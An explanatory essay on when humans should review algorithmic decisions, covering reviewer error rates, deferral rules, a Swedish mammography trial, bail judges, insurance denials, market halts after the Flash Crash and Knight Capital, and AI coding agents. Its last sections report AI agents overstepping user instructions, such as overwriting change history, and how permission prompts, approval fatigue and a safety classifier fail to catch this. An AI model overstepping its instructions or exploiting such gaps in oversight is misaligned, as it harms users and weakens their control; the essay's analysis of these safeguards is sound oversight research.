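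Reviewers can also wait a long time to learn whether they were right. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used two years of follow-up to establish which women were healthy. A radiologist who waited that long for feedback would hardly remember the image. She could instead practise on old mammograms, recording her own view, looking at the AI's suggestion and then learning the outcome within a minute. Lenders could do the same with old loans, although they don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

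### When mistakes are rare

Even a skilled reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects if the algorithm is rarely wrong. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses only 1% of the correct ones. She corrects 40 errors but introduces 99, so the total rises from 100 to 159.

For overrides to be useful, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct decision. If she catches 40% of the mistakes, she can reverse at most about 0.4% of the correct decisions.

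Training the reviewer to spot more mistakes would do little good. If she caught all 100 but still reversed 99 correct decisions, the office would have paid for 10,000 reviews to remove a single error. If she still caught only 40 but reversed 0.2% of the correct decisions instead of 1%, she would add about 20 errors, and the total would fall to 80.

The office could achieve part of this by having a second reviewer check her reversals. There are only 139, so he could examine each one carefully. If he approves 80% of the good reversals and 20% of the bad ones, the office fixes 32 mistakes and makes about 20 correct decisions wrong. That leaves 88 errors, fewer than the algorithm made alone. He should reach his own view before he learns what his colleague decided, since the two-person crews that Skitka and colleagues studied did no better than people working alone.

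Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the reviewer corrects 40 refusals of urgent treatment but allows 99 unnecessary blood tests, the review is probably worth having. Its benefit equals its harm when correcting one mistake does about two and a half times as much good as overturning one correct decision does harm.

What reviewers look for is usually more common in experiments than at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and half the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used came from women with cancer. Someone who checks 50 decisions a day from an algorithm that is wrong 1% of the time will see a mistake every other day, on average. She may become less alert than the people in these studies, so the studies may overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

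### Testing the reviewers

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing in test cases whose right answers it knows, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with their wrong suggestions. If it plants 50 mistakes in a reviewer's work over several months and she reverses 20, her catch rate is about 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The office also needs to plant correct decisions, because a reviewer who reversed everything would catch every mistake. Needless reversals are harder to measure. If a reviewer reverses 5 of 500 correct decisions, her measured rate is 1%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Her work stops being useful at 0.4%, which is within that range, so the office would need more test cases or would have to combine several reviewers' results.

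The test cases must look like ordinary ones, and the office must make sure that nobody acts on them. It should also avoid planting too many, because reviewers may pay more attention than usual if mistakes suddenly become common.

The office can also test how much the algorithm's recommendations influence reviewers. It could show the recommendation at the start in a random half of cases and ask for the reviewer's own view first in the rest. If reviewers' decisions match the algorithm's in 98% of the first group and their initial views match in 90% of the second, seeing the recommendation first has raised agreement by eight percentage points. The office would need to know the right answers to tell whether the extra agreement is an improvement.

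Records of overrides are easier to collect. For each case, the office can store the recommendation, the reviewer's decision, her reason and the time she took. If an audit suggests that 100 of 10,000 decisions were wrong and she overrode three, she caught three mistakes at most. More overrides wouldn't show that she was doing well, however, since the weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the stronger ones. Cigna's monthly scorecards were even less useful, because they showed doctors how many PxDx cases they had handled but not whether any of the denials were right.

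Appeals are also an unreliable guide to how often denials are wrong. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal, and some people have reported this as the error rate. But only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they may have had the strongest cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that across Medicare Advantage, the private plans within America's public health insurance for older people, insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

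Appeals therefore overturned roughly 10% of all denials. The share that was wrong could be close to that or far higher, since nobody reconsidered the 88% that patients didn't appeal. To find out, an independent doctor could examine a few hundred of those, chosen at random.

### A signature that protects the institution

Without such tests, human review can make a bad algorithm look acceptable, which is Ben Green's objection to oversight rules. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, too many for an agency to let it decide alone. The agency adopts it anyway because it expects a human reviewer to catch most of the mistakes. If she catches only one in ten, 9% of the decisions are still wrong, not counting any correct ones she wrongly changes.

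The Cigna case shows how this could happen. ProPublica reports that many American states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the company denies them on medical grounds. If former employees are right, PxDx supplied a doctor's signature without the review these rules are meant to guarantee. A former official who helped create PxDx said that he and his colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved the system.

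Green's objection is strongest where nobody has measured what errors reviewers catch. An agency could answer it by testing its reviewers before adopting an algorithm, and rejecting the algorithm if it would be acceptable only if they performed better than they did in the test.

Reviewers may also need protection. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Züger and colleagues cite a similar criticism by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who objects to giving people this role without enough training or a proper explanation of their task.

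This is compatible with Albright's finding, in which the Kentucky judges apparently used the algorithm as protection from blame. A reviewer who follows the algorithm's advice can point to it afterwards, though the institution can reply that the final decision was hers. If she rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong, she has no such defence. An institution that wants her to use her judgement therefore has to give her the time and information to do so, and accept its share of the blame when it doesn't.

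### Do judges rely on algorithms too much?

Research on judges is more reassuring. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools or use them as shortcuts. In the Dane County trial, decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of the cases where the judge saw it. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the algorithm's advice had less influence over time.

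Laboratory experiments have had similar results. Participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who received advice predicted better than people who didn't, but still considerably worse than the algorithm, and most of them would have done better if they had relied on it more.

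The 70% figure from Dane County is by itself weak evidence of reliance, because the judge would often have reached the same decision without the tool. Seeing the recommendation changed decisions only modestly, and the judge often ignored advice to be more cautious. The b in McLaughlin and Spiess's model seems to have been small there.

In Kentucky, by contrast, the recommendation had a large effect. One possible reason is that it favoured leniency, and so gave judges some protection from criticism if a lenient decision went wrong. Judges who are already willing to release people need that protection less. This would explain why the two sets of judges responded so differently, but no study has tested it directly.

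Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States, and call for more research on how judges' behaviour changes over time. Their conclusion also doesn't apply to every kind of reviewer. A bail judge takes one case at a time, receives information beyond the score and can reject the advice for any reason. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without seeing a patient's records has almost no opportunity to disagree, even if she is sceptical of the software.

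## Which cases should go to a person?

A doctor with ten seconds for 50 denials can't review any of them. If the software settled the clear cases and passed her only five, she could read each one properly. Choosing those five requires a deferral rule. For example, Freddie Mac suggested that lenders give a full review to mortgage applicants with credit scores between 620 and 660. A better rule would consider not only the applicant's score but also how often the reviewer would be wrong and what the reviewer's time costs.

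### When is a case worth passing on?

The oldest version of deferral is the reject option, which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed for machines that read characters. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, the machine can reject it and leave it to a clerk. Under Chow's rule, the machine should reject a character whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a rejection costs $30 and an error costs $600, it should reject any character with more than a 5% chance of being misread.

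Because Chow's rule gives every rejection the same price, it takes no account of how good the clerk is. Suppose the algorithm's chance of error on a case is a, the person's is u, an error costs k and a review costs r, including any harm from the wait. Letting the algorithm decide costs a × k on average, and passing the case on costs u × k + r. The case should go to a person when

a > u + r/k

If people err in 15% of cases, the limit is 15% + 30/600, or 20%. If the score is the probability that "yes" is right, and the algorithm picks the likelier answer, it will be wrong 20% of the time at a score of either 0.80, where it says yes, or 0.20, where it says no. Cases with scores between 0.20 and 0.80 therefore go to a person. At 0.75, for example, the algorithm's errors would cost $150 per case on average, while a person's errors would cost $90 and the review $30.

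But cases that are hard for the algorithm are often hard for people too. If people err in 30% of these cases, the limit rises to 35% and the band shrinks to scores between 0.35 and 0.65. The case at 0.75 would now cost $210 for a person to decide, so the algorithm should decide it. An office that measures its staff's error rate across all cases, including easy ones, will therefore send too many cases to people. If people err in 45% or more of the hard cases, a $30 review never saves money.

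The band is centred on 0.5 only because both kinds of error are equally bad. The lender in the plumber's case loses $1,800 on a default and forgoes $200 by refusing someone who would have repaid, so without a review it should refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 10%. If a review costs $30 and the loan officer wrongly approves 15% of those who would default and wrongly refuses 15% of those who would repay, applicants with a chance of default between about 4% and 32% should go to the officer.

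All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that "yes" is the right answer in about 80% of the cases scored 0.80. An overconfident algorithm decides cases that it should send to a person.

### Learning when to defer

To apply the rule, an office needs the person's chance of error on each kind of case, which it can estimate from past decisions. In an approach known as learning to defer, the developer trains the system to minimise the errors of the algorithm and the person together, instead of training the algorithm alone and adding a cutoff afterwards. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and co-authors with introducing this approach, which they set out in *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

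In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. The training data contain the facts of each case, the right answer and the expert's decision. The classifier's mistakes count against the system in cases the rejector keeps, and the expert's mistakes count against it in cases the rejector passes on.

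Training both parts together lets the classifier specialise. Suppose 60 of every 100 loan applicants have a salary and 40 are self-employed, and the loan officer misjudges 12% of the self-employed. A simple scorecard fitted to everyone misjudges 10% of the salaried applicants. If the bank sends all the self-employed to the officer, it makes 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 errors per 100 applicants. A scorecard fitted only to salaried applicants might misjudge 6% of them, which would reduce the total to 8.4. It would be very inaccurate for self-employed applicants, but the officer decides those cases.

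A count of errors jumps from one whole number to the next, so a computer can't easily reduce it by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth function and prove that, given enough data, minimising that function also leads to the fewest errors. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that, despite such guarantees, when a developer has to use a limited class of models, training can miss a flawless combination even if that class contains one.

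The data is hard to get in practice. The bank needs officers' decisions on ordinary applications as well as difficult ones, and those decisions go out of date when an officer leaves or improves. Later researchers have extended the method to several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of sorting cases by score is the MASAI breast screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

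In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. That implies about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the measured reduction of 44.2%.

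Screening with AI found more cancers with fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29% (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%), with no significant increase in false positives. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found rates of 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* notes was not yet statistically significant.

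A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to count the new method as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%. It met that standard, since the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

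The mammography trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% reduction reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

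Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The next screening might have caught some of the extra cancers, and others may never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, sees a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but the trial hasn't shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

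The trial also does not show what the sorting achieved by itself, because radiologists in the AI group saw the software's marks as well. The marks may explain why they found more cancers with fewer readings. MASAI is evidence for using a score to decide how much human attention a case gets. It does not show whether some cases need none, since a person read every mammogram.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that question. The AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). A single human reading of a low-risk mammogram may therefore add little, but even a small benefit can justify it. Using invented figures, if a reading costs $10 and a missed cancer does $100,000 of harm, the reading pays for itself by preventing one miss in 10,000 mammograms, provided it doesn't also cause many false alarms.

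### Automate, assist or leave the person alone?

When a case goes to a person, the office must also decide whether to show them the algorithm's estimate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested these choices by having people classify statements as true or false. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, but the participants could look things up.

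The researchers first showed 1,501 Americans 30 statements each, along with the AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, and measured how often people were right at each level of the estimate. The deferral rule needs this to estimate a person's chance of error in each case. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people classified 62% of the statements correctly, while the AI could do no better than guessing. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI.

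The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the cases between 0.33 and 0.69. Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy against alternatives on new participants. They didn't need participants to test full automation because they could calculate its accuracy.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
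| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than either full automation or having people decide with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate on their share of the cases made no detectable difference, because they received only cases where the estimate was not very informative. An office that worries about automation bias could withhold the estimate from reviewers in such cases and lose almost nothing. If a person has to decide every case, the estimate is worth showing, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked as well as an exact percentage.

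People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Professionals may make different mistakes. Agarwal and co-authors found in earlier research that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement.

The gain from involving people shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with internet access. Alone, it classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5%, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of those cases lie near the edge of the band, where people are barely better than the AI, so even a cheap review would seldom be worth paying for. Giving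 people the final say on every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The results apply less to the baker's loan, because anyone, including the AI, can look up a Wikipedia fact, but the loan officer may know about a contract that no search would find.

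Advice is more useful when the person and the algorithm know different things. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people overlook that the AI has some of the same evidence they do. Suppose a missed payment doubles a borrower's odds of default from 1:9 to 2:9, an 18% chance, and the algorithm's score already includes this. A loan officer who sees the missed payment in the file and doubles the odds again gets 31%.

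### Advice for the cases people find hard

An office can also change what the algorithm advises. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people played a hiring game with 25 imaginary applicants. Players knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, so players needed no help with them. Good hires made up 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

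The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring any personality type in which at least half the applicants were good. An alternative version excluded the engineers and used only the sales and communications applicants. This reversed the advice for one of the five types, in which most of the good applicants were engineers.

Players without advice made the right decision 69.5% of the time. Ordinary advice raised this to 76.2%, about what the algorithm would have achieved alone, and advice based on the difficult applicants raised it to 81.6%. If players had obeyed that advice blindly, they would have turned away good engineers, but they mostly knew when to ignore it.

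McLaughlin and Spiess also tested two versions that gave no recommendation for some personality types. Players using them got 78.8% and 80.1% right, better than players who got ordinary advice on every applicant. The better of the two did not differ significantly from the best version. Withholding advice on some cases can therefore help, but advice designed for the cases where people are unsure did at least as well.

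The game made this design easy because the researchers knew exactly which applicants players would find hard. Even so, 376 of the 961 players who received advice misunderstood something about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits for them were unclear. A bank could try something similar by designing its advice around applications that its own officers disagree on.

### Does the expert know something the data lack?

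Letting an algorithm decide every case can be a mistake even if it is more accurate than the staff, as Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) show in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. An expert may be inconsistent and use the recorded facts poorly but still have information the algorithm doesn't have, and her overall accuracy won't reveal this.

One way to test whether experts use information that isn't in the record is to compare cases that are the same on paper. Suppose a hospital finds ten pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one turned out to need admission. A doctor who knew nothing beyond the record would have an even chance of admitting the right patient in each pair. She would choose correctly in nine or more pairs only about 1% of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation for such a result.

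Exact matches are rare in real data, so the computer pairs the most similar records it can find. It then randomly swaps the doctor's two decisions within some of the pairs, counts the errors and repeats the process many times. If her actual decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, she probably used private information. But if the paired records aren't similar enough, she may get the same result just by using the record skilfully.

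Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but they still found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked.

Even then, letting doctors overrule the score whenever they like could do more harm than good. The hospital could instead record each doctor's impression and feed it into the algorithm as another input. If the test finds nothing, accuracy is a weaker reason for human review, though a small sample can miss real knowledge.

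Lenders would have trouble using the test on yes-or-no decisions because they don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. They could instead ask loan officers to rate the risk of each loan before granting it, then check whether the ratings predict defaults among borrowers with the same score.

Successful help can make the records misleading. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who meet regularly with students and use what they learn about their interests and struggles to decide whom to support. If an adviser spots a student who is about to drop out and persuades her to stay, the records show support for someone who was apparently never at risk. The paper therefore treats a link between advisers' choices and students' later results as necessary, but not sufficient, for showing expertise.

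### When the algorithm is confidently wrong

The main weakness of deferral by confidence is that it can miss cases that depend on private information. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 applicants who each have a 5% chance of qualifying, according to a well-calibrated score. Fifty of them do qualify, most because of a hospital letter that never reached their file. Nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 950. No one reviews any of the 1,000 cases, because their scores are all far outside the band from 0.20 to 0.80.

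If a reviewer who errs 15% of the time checked everybody, they would correct about 42 of the 50 wrong refusals but wrongly approve about 142 other applicants, at a cost of $30,000. Instead of reviewing everybody, the office needs ways to find the cases that need review without relying on the algorithm's confidence.

**Stakes.** Raising the cost of an error from $600 to $6,000 widens the band only slightly. The limit falls from 20% to 15.5%, and it can never fall below the reviewer's own error rate of 15%. Higher stakes are a stronger reason to improve the review than to review more cases. Suppose a $300 hearing, at which the applicant can explain her situation, cuts the reviewer's error rate to 5%. With $600 at stake, the limit would be 55%, so a hearing would never be worth its cost. With $6,000 at stake, the limit would be 10%, so anyone with a score between 0.10 and 0.90 should get a hearing.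 For the gravest decisions, such as taking a child from its parents, an office could hold a hearing whatever the score, if hearings bring out enough missing facts that reviewers make fewer errors than the algorithm even when scores are near 0 or 1.

A mistake does less harm if someone can still correct it. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100 at once and another $5,000 if nobody corrects it. If an institution corrects 90% of its mistakes in time, the average cost is $100 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $600. If it can't correct any, the cost is $5,100. Often one of the two possible decisions is easier to reverse, so the institution can automate that one and leave the other to a person. For example, a bank's software could hold a suspicious payment for an hour, but closing the customer's account would require a member of staff.

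Applicants could request reviews themselves, since they may know about the missing letter even though the office doesn't. Suppose 60% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others ask for a review. The office gets about 78 requests, and 30 of them (38%) concern real mistakes, compared with 5% of refusals in general. The same reviewer would now correct about 25 mistakes and introduce about seven. Preventing a net 18 errors at $600 each is worth about $11,000, and the reviews cost about $2,300. The reviewer may also err less often than usual, because applicants can bring the letter.

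This works only if people ask. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the office would hear from two or three of the 50 wrongly refused applicants. Some people also find it harder to deal with an office, perhaps because they are ill. The office can help by telling each applicant which facts it used, so that she can see what is missing, and by accepting a request without a formal appeal. It can do both even if the law gives her no right to a review.

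The office can review a random sample of its automated decisions, including approvals, to find mistakes that the algorithm doesn't flag and the applicant doesn't notice. A sample of 300 of the 1,000 refusals would contain about 15 of the wrong ones, enough to show that hospital letters keep going missing. The office could then ask every applicant for the letter, which would help far more people than correcting the sampled cases. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%.

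The sample also shows how well people decide the cases that the algorithm normally decides alone. Without it, the office would see human decisions only on cases inside the band, and couldn't tell whether the band was still in the right place. But the reviewer has to look beyond the file, for instance by telephoning the applicant. If she uses only the information the algorithm used, she will probably agree with a mistaken refusal, and the office will record it as correct.

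## What if decisions come too fast for anyone to review?

Deferral rules work when a decision can wait for a reviewer, and later sampling works when someone can still correct the decision next month. But in financial markets, a faulty program can make thousands of trades before anyone notices a problem. AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. They can ask permission before each step, but they may ask so often that people stop reading the requests.

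### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Mother Jones (2010) quotes the report's figures for the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

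One seller had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. Between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, it sold about 35,000, worth roughly $1.9 billion. Buyers who wanted to hold the contracts bought far fewer than were on offer, and other traders rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price then dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in around half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could place or cancel orders but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%.

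A person can barely notice a price fall in half a second, and even five seconds is too short to find out what caused it. The five-second pause did give buyers a chance to place orders, but the price might have recovered without it, and there is no way to test that.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how people at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had 45 minutes to act but couldn't stop the losses. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

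Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old code could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In late July 2012, Knight set out to replace the old code with new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

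On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. It kept sending out orders to fill them, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Nobody could have approved these trades one by one, since there were about 1,500 a second. Approval would also have been useless, because the error was visible only in the total. The average trade was for about 100 shares and would have looked normal.

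Senior staff at Knight saw unusually large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the screen they were watching didn't show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and had no connection to the controls for sending orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

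Knight's staff had a better chance to step in before the market opened. Between 8.01 and 9.30 am, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and an error in it. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

### Limits set in advance

When decisions come too fast for people to review each one, they can set a limit in advance on how much risk they will accept. A computer then stops activity as soon as the limit is reached, which gives people time to investigate. After the Flash Crash, CFTC commissioner Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*.

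Even a rough limit can prevent most of the harm. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, stopping the router at $50 million in positions, 25 times the account's limit, would have kept the loss to about $3.5 million.

The SEC already required something similar. In November 2010 it adopted the market access rule, which makes brokers use pre-trade limits to block orders that look mistaken or would take a customer or the firm past a set amount of credit or capital. Knight was the first firm the SEC (2013) charged under this rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty.

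A kill switch cuts off all of a system's orders at once. It can work automatically or require a person to activate it. Knight had an automatic shutdown that stopped some of one trading group's strategies if they lost too much money, but the router had nothing similar.

Exchanges have their own limits, which apply to everyone. WatersTechnology's *SEC Circuit Breaker Doesn't Go Far Enough* describes the halts introduced in June 2010, which paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved 10% in five minutes. In 2012, the SEC approved a trial of price bands, which block trades too far above or below a stock's recent price. Trading across the whole stock market also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, with further triggers at 13% and 20%.

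### What the limits cost and miss

A halt also stops people who have a good reason to trade. *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), from the American law firm Sidley, notes that some share-index futures can't rise or fall more than 5% overnight. If bad news makes a contract worth 8% less, its owner may not find a buyer until the limit changes, because even the lowest price allowed is more than the contract is worth.

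The whole-market halts were triggered in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. An industry review by the MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". This is encouraging, but the industry was judging its own safeguard, and there was no similar crash without halts for comparison.

The costs are easier to weigh for a single firm. If false stops cost a broker $800,000 a year in lost business, the limit would still pay for itself by preventing one loss the size of Knight's every 575 years.

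A limit catches only the kinds of errors it checks for. Knight had a control that stopped the router from sending orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, which customers had sent before the market opened, and it couldn't have caught wrong orders at normal prices anyway.

Price bands have a similar gap. A stock at the edge of its band can stay there for up to 15 seconds before trading pauses. But if buyers are bidding below the band while sellers' offers are still inside it, trading can dry up without triggering the pause. SEC staff counted about 2.07 million cases between May and August 2014 in which a bid or offer was outside the band, mostly in smaller companies' shares. The vast majority lasted less than five minutes, but more than 4,000 lasted over half an hour.

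People also tend to write limits that address only the last accident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the real market. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

### When users approve almost everything

Unlike Knight's staff, who had no chance to approve the router's orders, users of AI agents can often approve every step. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks permission before it edits files or runs commands on a user's computer.

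*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight of AI agents becomes less effective over time. A user has to judge the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the consequences of each step while trying to finish her own work. The paper calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. As the agent takes over more of the work, she also gets less practice at it, so she becomes worse at recognising mistakes.

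If developers train later agents by counting every approval as a sign of good work, a tired user's click will reward the agent as much as a careful user's. Training may then favour plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, which will make the next user's review harder.

Figures from Anthropic support the claim about fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the rate had risen to 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and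 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who saw 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start, which would make the fall over a session look larger than it was. Even so, a check that misses about six in seven obvious dangers offers very little protection.

Many users have chosen not to review every command. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

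The argument that users lose their skills has weaker support. Much of it comes from research on other kinds of automation, people's own accounts, and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. Critics reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* counters that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts as the user tries to keep up. That difference may make adapting harder, but only a study of the same users over months or years could show whether they adapt.

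### Permission for kinds of action

A user can decide which kinds of action need a check instead of approving every step. In Claude Code's auto mode, launched in March 2026, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because programmers can restore earlier versions. Most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to a separate AI model called a classifier, which blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for.

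In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share caught by just over half a percentage point.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the dangers were obvious. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program hasn't given it permission to overwrite the record of earlier changes.

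Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own programming but checks each comment his agent writes on a colleague's work before it goes out.

People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to a series of single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those users may just have wanted something different, so the figure doesn't show that people catch more dangers this way. But it is a reason to try letting an agent finish a sensible portion of the work before showing all the changes together.

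Auto mode also has a version of a market halt. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to go back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program stops. This can catch an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but not one that does serious damage with a single action the classifier allows.

### Can anyone undo it?

After a halt, exchanges can reverse some mistakes because every trade is recorded and they have the authority to cancel it. They cancelled many trades made at absurd prices after the Flash Crash, though Knight's losses show that this protection is incomplete. Some other actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a stranger has already read or deleting the only copy of a file.

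An agent's designer therefore has to make actions reversible before the agent takes them. For example, the agent can delete a file by moving it to a folder that the computer empties after 30 days. The agent shouldn't be able to empty that folder itself, or a single mistake could still destroy the file permanently.

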